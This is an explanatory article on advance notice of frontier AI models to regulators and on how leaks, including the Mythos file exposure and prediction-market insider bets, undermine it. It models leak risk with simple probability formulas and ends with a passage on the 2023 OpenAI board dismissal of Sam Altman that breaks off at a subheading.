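# Advance notice and leaks in frontier AI safety commitments

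## What advance notice is and why leaks threaten it

In AI governance, advance notice means telling a government or another chosen recipient about an AI model, or about a failure of one, before the public hears of it. It mainly concerns *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The practice is new. Belfield (2025) recalled in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that only a year earlier, states had no warning that a company was training a powerful new model and first heard of it from the company's blog post.

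At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to be open about how they assess and limit the risks of their models, and to share details too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments. Legislators and agencies have since asked for notice of a model before its release and for a prompt report when something goes wrong. Under arrangements like these, some outsiders have information for a time that the public does not. A *leak*, in which the information reaches people outside the intended group before the planned time, can end that period early.

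### Notice, publication, licences and testing access

A *notification duty* is an obligation, legal or voluntary, to tell a named recipient something, usually in confidence. A *publication duty* is an obligation to tell everyone, with no confidential stage. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, contains both. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), by Kodama and Chen of the AI testing group METR, explains that large developers must post on their websites a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any catastrophic risk they find in their internal use of their models. The framework is already public, so only the summaries can be leaked.

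A *licence* is permission to release. Where the law requires one, the developer must wait until an authority agrees; under a notification duty, the developer tells the authority and then decides for itself. American officials blurred the two in early 2026, when some of them likened the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve a new drug before anyone sells it. The order that President Trump signed that June took the opposite approach, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lets developers show certain models to the government early if they choose, and nothing in that scheme authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer that fears a leak can therefore release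 the model ahead of schedule if it has only volunteered to give notice, but not if it needs a licence.

*Testing access* means that the recipient can use the model, whereas notice alone might be a letter with a description and a date. Testing access always includes notice, since an evaluator who is using a model knows that it exists. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI recommends that evaluators have at least twenty business days with a model before release. Testing access also puts more at risk than a letter does. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of practices that officials compiled before the first AI Safety Summit, warned that evaluators who download a model onto their own hardware make its theft or leak more likely. It suggested that they work through a controlled interface unless security is adequate.

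### Periods and stages

The *notice period* is the time between telling the first outside recipient and telling the public. If a developer briefs a regulator on 1 March and announces its model on 31 March, the notice period is 30 days. Official figures do not always cover the whole notice period. Trump's order provides for government access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". If the government used all 30 days and those partners then had the model for two weeks before any public announcement, the notice period would be 44 days, and people outside the company would have to keep the secret throughout.

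An *embargo* is an agreement or rule that recipients keep information confidential until a set time. For example, a developer might show outside testers a draft safety report on condition that they publish nothing before nine o'clock on launch day. Unlike an ordinary confidentiality agreement, which may run indefinitely, an embargo ends at a time all parties know. Software security has long had a similar practice, in which a researcher who finds a flaw often tells the software maker privately and publishes after a delay.

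*Staged access* means letting successive groups use a model, starting with a few testers and ending with the public. A developer might open a new model to its own staff, then to the security teams of some banks and hospitals, and then to paying customers. *Staged disclosure* means telling successive groups what a model can do, whether or not they may use it. For example, a regulator might read the full results of a test of whether the model can help with biological weapons, while other developers get a summary and the public gets a paragraph.

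The UK document advised developers to deploy in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones, and to give central government bodies complete information, other AI companies less, and the public a general version. Information about a model can spread without access to it. A company may announce what a model can do months before it lets any outsider use it, and a leaked description spreads knowledge of the model without changing who can use it.

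*Reporting window* is the usual term for the maximum time allowed between a defined starting event and an incident report. Under SB 53, a developer generally has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services.

### Who receives the notice

In the United States, the main contact for developers that want government testing is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

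The center began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. By late November 2026, NIST's page for it was titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The federal government had by then adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, which Terrill (2026) examined in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The agreements with developers predate the new title and use the name CAISI.

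Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation that tests leading systems before public release. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives reports of serious incidents from developers that have signed the Code of Practice. The rest are state authorities in America. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models.

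The named recipient is often an office with several staff, and information given to one of these bodies may well reach others. Evaluators from across the US government can take part in CAISI's tests. The UK document envisaged central authorities passing information selectively to other parts of government. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposed that states use an existing platform for financial regulators to exchange confidential safety reports.

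### What notice is for

The most immediate use of advance notice is testing. Evaluators need people and computing power ready when a model is finished, and Belfield argued that they prepare better if they know the date in advance. Their results can then change the model. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute uses its findings to develop stronger safeguards with the companies.

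Notice also gives defenders time to prepare. If a new model is unusually good at breaking into computers, a national cybersecurity agency would want to strengthen the likely targets before criminals can use the model. Belfield added that police forces, schools, universities and retraining services might also have to adjust to a powerful new system. He also thought that governments taken by surprise could overreact and restrict the wrong things, so developers have some reason of their own to give warning.

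Advance notice also helps make companies accountable. If a company states beforehand what it expects a model to be capable of, who will test it and how many weeks they will have, others can check those statements later. But if a statement is confidential, only its recipient can check it. Even the terms of notice can be secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 and had still not published it by 10 September.

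These purposes need different audiences. Testing works with a dozen people who can keep a secret. Warning every school and job centre in a country effectively makes the information public, so Belfield counted it among the benefits of telling the public. The hard cases are groups in between, such as hospital security teams, which have too many people to keep a secret reliably but whose preparations are most useful if attackers have not yet heard.

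### What secrecy protects

Some information is dangerous in itself. The UK document distinguished between reporting summary results of dangerous capability tests, which may be useful, and publishing the detailed techniques used to elicit those capabilities, which may help others do the same. News that a model has a dangerous ability can also prompt others to seek it.

Leaks can also expose trade secrets, such as a developer's training data and the amount and cost of the computing it uses. Developers keep release dates secret too, because a rival that learns a date can bring forward its own launch. The risk extends beyond developers, since an official or contractor who knows that a listed company is about to launch an important model could trade on that information. The UK document recommended legal advice and confidentiality agreements to protect market-sensitive data that developers share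 with third parties, and cautioned against privileged access that would favour some firms over others.

Secrecy before release also gives the developer time to finish its safety documentation and prepare its customers, and gives officials time to decide what to tell the public. That way, people first learn about the model from a full account rather than a rumour.

Some of this information is more worth keeping secret than the rest, and some is harder to keep secret. Belfield observed that the location of a very large training run is getting harder to hide, because a gigawatt computing cluster is economical for little else and satellites can see the gas turbines. Secrets also stay sensitive for different lengths of time. A release date loses its value to rivals on the day of release, so an embargo suits it well. A technique for getting a model to help with a pathogen may stay dangerous for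 years, and launching the model doesn't make the technique safe to publish.

### The problem, in one invented case

The risk of leaks is a more serious drawback of advance notice than the paperwork. Belfield considered the objection that sharing information would burden companies and found it weak, because they already hold everything he proposed that they share, and writing it up would cost a small fraction of what a training run does. But notice only works if the information stays confidential for a period, and a developer that expects a leak may shorten that period or skip it.

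Suppose a developer finishes a model in April, and the developer's own tests show that it finds security flaws in common hospital software far faster than anything on the market. The company plans to release the model on 31 May. No law requires it to notify a regulator, but it plans to write to one on 1 May, thirty days before the release. The letter would include the test results, the release date and an offer to let the regulator test the model.

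If all goes well, the regulator spends the first week setting up its testers and the next two confirming the results. Around day 20 it approaches the firms that make the hospital software, and they begin writing fixes. In the last days it warns the hospitals. Nearly all the benefit comes late, when the number of people who know is also rising.

Now suppose that on day 8 a newspaper reports that the company has a model that can break into hospitals. The testers have barely started and nobody has fixed anything. Attackers have learnt where to look, although they cannot use the model itself. A competitor moves up its own launch, and the company has only a half-finished statement to use when answering questions.

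The company's managers can foresee a leak before they send any notice. They could instead announce the model to everyone on 1 May, in their own words and with the safety documentation complete. No reporter could then break the news first, but the regulator would get no head start, and the hospitals would hear at the same time as people who might attack them. The managers could also choose a middle course, such as giving ten days' notice instead of thirty, sending two named officials a letter that leaves out the release date, or announcing the model early but holding back its release until 31 May.

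The best choice depends on things the managers know poorly. Several hundred employees have already heard about the model, so it could leak even if the managers don't write to the regulator, and they would have to guess how much the letter adds to that risk. They would also have to judge how much worse a leak would be than announcing the model early by choice, and what the regulator would accomplish with the extra days. A leak would hurt the company immediately, through lost surprise and bad headlines, while losing the regulator's head start would mostly hurt hospitals and their patients, who have no part in the decision. The letter is ready on 30 April, and the managers have to decide whether to send it.

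## Kinds of leak and how the risk grows with people and time

AI leaks have happened in five ways: a company exposes files by accident, an insider tells the press, a recipient of confidential information tells others, someone trades on the information, or outsiders infer it from public traces. The managers' letter would mainly raise the chance that a recipient talks or trades. It would have little effect on the other three, which can happen whether or not a company has written to a regulator.

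### Five ways AI secrets have got out

The best-documented accidental leak came to light on 26 March 2026, when Fortune revealed that Anthropic was testing an unannounced model called Claude Mythos. Anthropic stored its blog posts, images and documents in a system that made every file public unless someone marked it private. Anyone who knew how to send the right request could retrieve unpublished files without logging in (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*). Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, put the number of exposed files at close to 3,000. Many were discarded banners and logos, but one was a draft blog post announcing the model. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, had found the material separately. Anthropic closed off access after Fortune alerted it.

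The draft described Mythos as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". It also set out a plan to give first access to organisations that defend software, and Anthropic did later restrict the release to selected organisations. The company confirmed less than the draft contained. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company as saying that it was testing the model with early-access customers, that the model was its most capable yet and that "human error" had exposed the files.

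Shares in cybersecurity companies fell the next day. London South East reported that by mid-afternoon in London, CrowdStrike was down 5.4%, Palo Alto Networks 5.5% and Tenable 8.3%. Some of the selling may have been based on a confused account of the news. XTB's *Anthropic leak and a cybersecurity sell-off* (2026), a broker's note, attributed the fall to the leak but described the product as Claude Code Security, a different Anthropic tool.

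An insider seems to have been the source of a February 2026 Wired story about OpenAI. The story reported an internal message in which Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told employees that the company had fired a colleague for using confidential information on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes the story at length. Any employee who saw the message could have passed it on. The law protects some employees who speak to outsiders as whistleblowers, but their disclosures end a notice period just as early as other leaks do.

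People who receive confidential briefings can leak them by the next day. On Tuesday 19 May 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and other companies on a planned executive order about advanced models. By Wednesday the news site The Information had the story from people familiar with the matter, according to Srivastava (2026), in *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review*. On 4 August officials briefed companies on the resulting testing framework, which was unpublished. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* described its contents the same day, citing several people briefed on the meetings. In both cases the government gave confidential information to companies, the reverse of a developer notifying a regulator.

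Trading on a secret can give it away even if the trader tells nobody. Prediction markets such as Polymarket let people bet on events such as the date of a company's next model release, and a sudden large bet visibly moves the price. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that the data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspected insider bets on OpenAI, some of them on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. It also reports that 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. In December 2025, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider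 Trading Suspicions* (2025).

These patterns don't prove insider trading. Unusual Whales looked for signs such as a new account and a large stake, but a fair test would also count the new accounts that bet heavily on the wrong date. OpenAI's dismissal of an employee is firmer evidence that at least one insider traded. Researchers see the AI bets as part of a wider pattern of informed trading. *ForesightFlow* (2026) lists several OpenAI launches alongside military operations among the documented cases. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites a study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues that examined 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and identified 1,950 that may have traded on non-public information of any kind.

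A trade can reveal a secret to other people, as a criminal case against a Google engineer shows. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Michele Spagnuolo used confidential data to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket in late 2025 by betting on Google's list of the year's most popular searches. Before Google published the list, users of the chat service Discord had noticed his account and were pointing one another to its bets, according to OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026). His lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). DeFi Rate's *A Google Insider?* reports that the same account had earlier won close to $150,000 betting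 on the release date of Google's Gemini 3.0 model, but the prosecutors' announcement does not mention that bet.

Outsiders can also infer a secret from material that never states it. Days after the Mythos exposure, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code. Paz studied the code and concluded that the company was preparing to launch a model internally named Capybara, apparently Mythos under another name. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that he thought it would probably come in a fast and a slow version. This case mixes inference with accident, since Paz worked from code published by mistake. A purer example would be satellites spotting gas turbines beside large computing clusters, as Belfield expected.

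### A formula for the risk

The *leak hazard* is the chance per day that confidential information gets out, given that it has not already. Let *a* be the background hazard from the company's own staff, its systems and any traces it leaves in public. Let *h* be the hazard that each outside recipient adds. With *n* recipients, the total hazard is *a* + *nh* per day.

Suppose the total is 2% a day. The secret then has a 98% chance of surviving the first day, 0.98 × 0.98 of surviving two, and 0.98 multiplied by itself thirty times, or about 55%, of surviving thirty. If a leak can happen at any moment, and not just once a day, the chance of surviving *t* days becomes exp(−(*a* + *nh*)*t*). The chance of a leak is whatever remains:

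P = 1 − exp(−(*a* + *nh*)*t*)

For illustration, suppose the background hazard is 0.01 a day and each recipient adds 0.0002. If the company notifies nobody (*n* = 0), the chance of a leak within 30 days is 1 − exp(−0.3), or 26%. If it notifies 50 people at the start, the chance is 1 − exp(−0.6), or 45%. The *added leak risk*, the part of the leak probability caused by giving notice, is the difference of about 19 percentage points. With 10 recipients, it is about 4 points.

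| Who receives notice during the 30 days | Chance of a leak | Added leak risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 26% | none |
| 10 people throughout | 30% | 4 points |
| 50 people for the last 10 days | 33% | 7 points |
| 10 people for 20 days, then 50 for the last 10 | 36% | 10 points |
| 50 people throughout | 45% | 19 points |

The added risk depends only on the number of recipients multiplied by the number of days they have the information. Telling fifty people thirty days ahead adds up to 1,500 recipient-days, while the arrangement that starts with ten people and widens to fifty adds up to 700. In the invented hospital software case, a few evaluators could begin testing on 1 May, and the larger group of software makers and hospital staff could get notice near the end. The regulator would keep its head start with about half the added risk of telling everyone at the beginning.

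The added leak risk simplifies to exp(−*at*) × (1 − exp(−*nht*)). The first factor is the chance that the secret would not have leaked without notice, and the second is the chance that a recipient would leak it. Giving notice therefore adds less risk at a company that already leaks heavily. With a background hazard of 0.03 a day, the chance of a leak without notice is 59%, and giving 50 people 30 days' notice adds about 11 percentage points instead of 19.

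Giving notice adds less risk than the chance of a leak from a recipient, because some of those leaks only come before one that would have happened from inside the company anyway. In the example with 50 recipients throughout, *a* and *nh* are equal, so recipients cause half of all leaks, or nearly 23 of the 45 points, but notice adds only 19 points.

### Grimes's model of how long secrets last

The result depends heavily on *h*, which is hard to measure. The best-known attempt to measure something like it is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), which estimates how long a faked Moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure could stay secret if large numbers of people knew. In its model, the chance of exposure within *t* years is L = 1 − exp(−*t*φ). The yearly hazard φ is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N, where N is the number of people who know the secret and *p* is each person's yearly chance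 of exposing it. When N*p* is small, φ is almost exactly N*p*, the equivalent of *nh*.

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that had come out. He used 30,000 people and six years for PRISM, an internet surveillance programme run by the US National Security Agency (NSA). He used 6,700 people and 25 years for the Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, and 500 people and six years for flawed forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out, which gave minimum values for *p* of about 4 in a million per year for PRISM and Tuskegee, and 245 in a million for the FBI. At the lowest rate, a secret that about 2,500 people share has a 95% chance of lasting five years.

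The illustrative *h* of 0.0002 a day comes to about 7% a year, some 300 times Grimes's highest estimate. At that estimate, telling 50 people 30 days in advance would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the risk, and the managers could send their letter without much worry. But people who have taken part in wrongdoing, and intelligence staff who can go to prison for talking, have stronger reasons to keep quiet than an official who might mention a product launch to a friend.

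Critics have found faults that push Grimes's estimates of *p* in both directions. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objected that all three of the secrets Grimes used had come out. Leaving out the secrets that never come out, which nobody can count, makes *p* too high. Hagen also objected that Grimes counted whole institutions as insiders, which makes *p* too low. For PRISM, Grimes used the NSA's entire staff of 30,000, but Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, thought the true number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, *p* for PRISM would be a hundred times higher. Grimes had acknowledged both problems, and deliberately chose large headcounts to make the conspirators look as discreet as possible.

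Grimes also made a mathematical mistake. In a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016), a reader using the name nmrqip pointed out that the formula assumes a fixed hazard, although Grimes had also applied it to groups that shrink as members die. Some of his curves therefore showed the chance of past exposure falling over time, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become secret again. Grimes soon published a fix in *Correction* (2016), which adds up the hazard over the whole period instead of using only its final value. His main results didn't change because they assumed groups of constant size. The corrected method also suits a company that brings in recipients gradually, and the rows above with a changing number of recipients use it.

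### Where the assumptions fail

The formula treats recipients as independent, but in practice they share offices, bosses and file servers. Suppose the managers think the regulator's staff are equally likely to be perfectly discreet or twice as leaky as assumed. The average *h* is still 0.0002, but the chance of a leak with 50 recipients falls from 45% to about 43%, because many of the leaks in the bad case would be duplicates. Shared systems also create a risk that doesn't depend on the number of recipients. The Mythos files became public through one misconfigured system, and a similar mistake at a regulator could expose a developer's letter. Each new organisation that stores the letter therefore adds some risk beyond that from its staff.

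One leak can also make another more likely. A reporter who hears a rumour from one official can call others to confirm it, and each call makes it easier for the next person to talk. If an outlet will publish only with two sources, a secret that three people know may be much safer than the formula implies, but as the group grows to fifty, the risk rises faster than the number of people.

Some recipients are also more likely to leak than others. If 49 of the 50 add a hazard of 0.0001 each and one careless person adds 0.0051, the total is the same as before. Leaving out that one person would cut the chance of a leak from 45% to 36%. A company rarely knows in advance who the careless person is, but it can give fewer details to offices with a record of leaks. It may also misjudge how many people know. Google told ABC News that Spagnuolo had found the search data through a tool available to all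 employees (*Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M*, 2026). When a secret is stored like that, the relevant count includes everyone who could look it up, which may be far more people than were meant to know.

The hazard is unlikely to stay constant either. Grimes's later *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* calls the process "memoryless", meaning that a month-old secret is as likely to leak the next day as a new one with the same number of insiders. The AI cases suggest otherwise, since both White House briefings leaked within about a day, when the news was fresh and companies had an interest in influencing it. At the illustrative rate, a meeting of 50 people would have only a 1% chance of leaking that fast. Two such cases can't establish a higher rate, because briefings that stay secret never make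 the news, but they are hard to reconcile with an *h* as low as 0.0002 for political news.

Bets on release dates cluster near the end of the period. The 13 accounts that bet on OpenAI's browser appeared less than two days before the launch. By then more people know the date, and traders tie up their money only briefly. Accidents may cluster there too, as staff load announcements onto websites. In 2018 the names of new iPhones appeared in a public file on Apple's website hours before their launch. A leak that late does much less harm than one on day 8, so the same overall chance of a leak can mean very different amounts of harm, depending on when the leak is likely to happen.

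The background hazard may also be rising each year. As Nolan pointed out, AI coding tools can now search public files and match their naming patterns automatically, which makes it easier for outsiders to find an exposed draft. If so, a leak becomes more likely for everyone, and sending a letter adds less to the risk.

### Leaks of existence and leaks of contents

Grimes assumed that a single leak is enough to expose a secret, but Hagen argued that it often isn't. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information. Little changed until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. Hagen thought Snowden's leak had more effect than the earlier ones because he had proof.

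AI leaks vary in the same way. A bet on a release date can reveal that a launch is near, but not what the model can do. The Mythos draft revealed the model's name, its strength at hacking and the plan for releasing it. The White House framework was already known to exist when details of its contents leaked in August. Axios published a description from people briefed on the meetings, not the text.

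A company can therefore estimate the risk that a model's existence leaks separately from the risk that its test results do. Suppose managers tell 50 officials that a model is coming but show the test results to only 10 of them. If the background hazard is 0.01 a day for each secret, the earlier figures give a 45% chance that the model's existence leaks within 30 days and a 30% chance that the results do. These chances are linked, since reporters who learn that a model exists will ask what it can do. Anthropic confirmed Mythos and its "meaningful advances" in cybersecurity only after Fortune had asked about the draft. For the model that finds flaws in hospital software, news of its existence would mainly spoil the company's surprise, while the test results could show attackers where to look.

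## Does the expectation of leaks favour sudden announcements?

On 30 April the managers with the hospital software model have three main options. They can notify the regulator and announce the model on 31 May as planned, tell nobody until 31 May, or announce everything on 1 May. The argument for announcing on 1 May has four steps:

1. Giving notice raises the chance of a leak.
2. A leak costs a company more than announcing the same news itself.
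3. Announcing early costs less than the leak the company can expect, meaning the cost of a leak multiplied by its probability.
4. A company that expects leaks should therefore announce at once and to everyone, without stages.

The result would be a *pre-emptive announcement*, made earlier or more abruptly than planned because the company expects a leak. It is hard to dispute that advance notice raises the risk of a leak, although the formula for leak risk implies that a handful of recipients raises it only slightly. The rest of the argument depends on the downsides and on which alternative the managers compare notice with.

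### Comparing notice with silence and with announcing now

Let *L* be the cost of a leak, *C* the cost of announcing now instead of on the planned date, and *B* the benefit of a completed notice period. Let P₀ be the chance of a leak within 30 days if the company stays silent, and P₁ the chance if it gives notice. Suppose also that a leak wipes out the whole benefit, which is roughly true in the hospital case because most of the benefit comes in the last days. The options then have these average results:

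- Give notice: (1 − P₁)*B* − P₁*L*
- Stay silent: −P₀*L*
- Announce now: −*C*

Notice is better than silence if (1 − P₁)*B* > (P₁ − P₀)*L*, and better than announcing now if (1 − P₁)*B* + *C* > P₁*L*.

In the earlier illustration with 50 recipients, the risk of a leak is 26% with silence (P₀) and 45% with advance notice (P₁). Notice therefore adds 19 percentage points of leak risk compared with silence. It adds the full 45 points compared with announcing now, because news that is already public can't leak.

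The two comparisons can therefore lead to different decisions. Suppose a leak would do 100 units of harm, a completed notice period would bring 40 units of benefit, and announcing now would do 20 units of harm.

| Option | Chance of a leak | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Announce on 1 May | none | −20 |
| Stay silent until 31 May | 26% | −26 |
| Notify 50 people on 1 May | 45% | −23 |
| Notify 10 people on 1 May and 40 more on 21 May | 36% | −10 |

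A manager would choose notifying 50 people by letter over staying silent, but would choose announcing now over sending the letter. However, 26 of the 45 points of risk that an announcement removes are background risk, so the company would have a reason to announce early even if nobody had asked it for notice.

The last row shows that the argument is incomplete. Even if announcing now does less harm than the expected leak, the managers would lose the benefit of notice, and they can reduce the risk of a leak by telling fewer people at first. In this example, the harm from announcing now (20) is well below the expected harm from a leak with 50 recipients (45), yet notifying in two stages is the best of the four options.

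The answer also depends on whose interests the managers count. Most of the benefit of notice goes to hospitals. If the managers count only a tenth of it, the two-stage plan scores −33 and announcing on 1 May scores much higher. For the hospitals, a leak on 8 May does about as much damage as an announcement on 1 May, since both come before any fixes. If *L* and *C* are equal, notice is always better than announcing now, because it offers a chance of avoiding the damage. The argument is therefore more convincing as a prediction of what self-interested companies will do than as advice on what they should do.

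A company can announce a model early without releasing it early. Anthropic kept to staged access for Claude Mythos after the leak, so a company that fears a similar leak doesn't need to abandon staged access in advance.

### Is it better to break bad news yourself?

Researchers in crisis communication call it *stealing thunder* when an organisation reveals its own bad news before someone else can. Lawyers do the same when they mention a client's criminal record before the other side brings it up. If the tactic works, that supports the claim that a leak harms an organisation more than an announcement does.

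In a typical experiment, everyone reads about the same failure by a company, but some participants read that the company disclosed it and others read that the news came from elsewhere. *Should the shady steal thunder?* describes such an experiment with 273 Dutch participants. The researchers also varied whether the company already had a good or bad reputation, and whether it had sold a harmful product or behaved immorally, making eight versions. They measured trust in the company and willingness to buy from it.

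In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), Lee found that the tactic worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. It also worked better on people strongly attached to the brand. It did not change how severe participants thought the crisis was.

That makes it less useful to an AI developer than it first appears. Customers may think better of a company that discloses the news first, but a model that can break into hospital networks is just as alarming when its developer announces it. Regulators and attackers are unlikely to feel much attachment to the brand. Readers may also see a sudden announcement of a powerful new model as advertising, and Lee's results suggest that this would weaken the effect.

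Announcing before a leak may not be enough by itself. *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication* (2021), based on research with Korean participants, also stresses transparent communication and what the company does afterwards. A company that announces a month early has less time to prepare for both.

Evidence from real crises is mixed. Zhou and Shin's *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?* compares six pairs of cases from Western and non-Western cultures. In each pair, one organisation disclosed its own crisis and the other didn't. Zhou and Shin concluded that self-disclosure may not be equally effective everywhere. Real cases are less artificial than invented scenarios, but organisations choose whether to disclose, so those that disclose first may differ in other ways from those that wait.

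Even a clear advantage for speaking first would not settle the managers' decision. The experiments compare two ways for bad news to come out, but the managers are choosing between a certain announcement and a leak that may never happen. If giving notice carries a 45% chance of a leak, announcing now is better only if a leak would do more than 2.2 times as much harm as announcing now, even assuming notice has no benefit. Silence carries a 26% chance, so a leak would have to do nearly four times as much harm for announcing now to be better than staying silent. Ratings of trust in a fictional company can't show whether real leaks are that much worse.

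A company can also sometimes delay its announcement and still break the news itself. If a reporter contacts the company before publishing, as Fortune did with Anthropic, and its statement is finished, it could release the statement then and lose little by having waited. This wouldn't work for a leak that spreads without warning, such as a burst of bets on a prediction market.

### Why companies' bad news comes in clusters

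Economists have modelled a related decision, in which a manager with private information about a company chooses when to reveal it to investors. In a simplified example, investors think that a company is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100, and that there is an even chance its manager knows the true figure. Managers who know the value is high will reveal it, so investors mark down a company that stays silent. They do not mark it down to zero, because its manager may not know the value.

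The price of a silent company is about 41, so a manager who knows that the company is worth 45 gains by revealing it, while one who knows that it is worth 35 gains by keeping quiet. If investors then learn from bad news about the whole industry that the company is worth at most 60, the price of a silent company falls to about 25. The manager whose company is worth 35 now has a reason to speak at once. Good news would have raised the price of a silent company and given quiet managers even less reason to speak.

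In *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011) developed a fuller model in which managers also choose when to speak. They showed that bad market news can trigger immediate disclosures and that good news slows them, so negative announcements cluster. Consistent with this, they noted that warnings of poor earnings cluster within industries and that companies issue them sooner when market conditions are poor, while good news doesn't cluster in this way.

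Bad outside news prompts more managers to speak than good news does, but only if they could have spoken before the news arrived. In the example, suppose they had no earlier chance, and bad news narrows the possible values to 0–60 while good news narrows them to 40–100. Either way, about 59% of the managers who know their company's value would reveal it, because the companies' likely values and the price investors put on a silent company shift together. If managers did have an earlier chance, those with the best figures have already spoken. The rest have weaker figures, and bad news gives some of them a reason to speak that good news would not.

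The model partly supports the argument for sudden announcements. It produces abrupt disclosures, but managers who expect outside news often wait for it, hoping it will be good. By the same logic, a developer that found a weakness in its own AI model might keep quiet until a rival admitted to a similar one, then disclose within days.

But news about an industry differs from a leak of a company's own secret, because a manager can still choose silence after the news but may have nothing left to hide after a leak. The prospect of a leak therefore makes waiting less attractive than it is in the model. The model also has only one audience, investors, and includes nobody who could use private notice to prepare. It can help explain when a company stops keeping a secret, but not whether its managers should write to the regulator first.

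### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Besides leaving defenders unready, announcing early gives a company less time to catch mistakes in its test results or to warn its partners. OpenAI's board had some of these problems when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. The directors also had to choose between telling others in advance and announcing at once, though their decision was about a person and not a model.

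The OpenAI directors who removed Sam Altman told very few people beforehand. Four of the six directors, Helen Toner, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, signed the termination document on 16 November, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023) reproduces Brockman's account of what followed. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and the board's choice as interim chief executive, found out on the night of the 16th. Altman was told on a video call at noon on Friday. Brockman got a link to his own call at 12:23, and OpenAI published the news at around the same time. The rest of the management team heard shortly afterwards.

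Microsoft, which had invested a reported $13 billion in OpenAI, had almost no warning. A source told Axios that Microsoft learnt the news one minute before the public. OODA Loop's *The Inside Story of Microsoft’s Partnership with OpenAI* describes a call at about 11:30, in which an OpenAI executive said the board would announce the dismissal within twenty minutes. On either account, Microsoft had no time to influence the decision or prepare for it.

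The board's public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Toner gave a fuller account in May 2024 on the podcast The TED AI Show. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and in some cases lied to it. For example, she said, the directors had learnt of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. By her account, two executives then came forward in October 2023 with their own complaints and supporting screenshots.

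Toner gave a similar reason in testimony for the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman told the court that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest.

An outside law firm, WilmerHale, later reviewed the dismissal for a committee of the new board. In the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the decision to a loss of trust rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

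#### Fear of a leak or fear of interference

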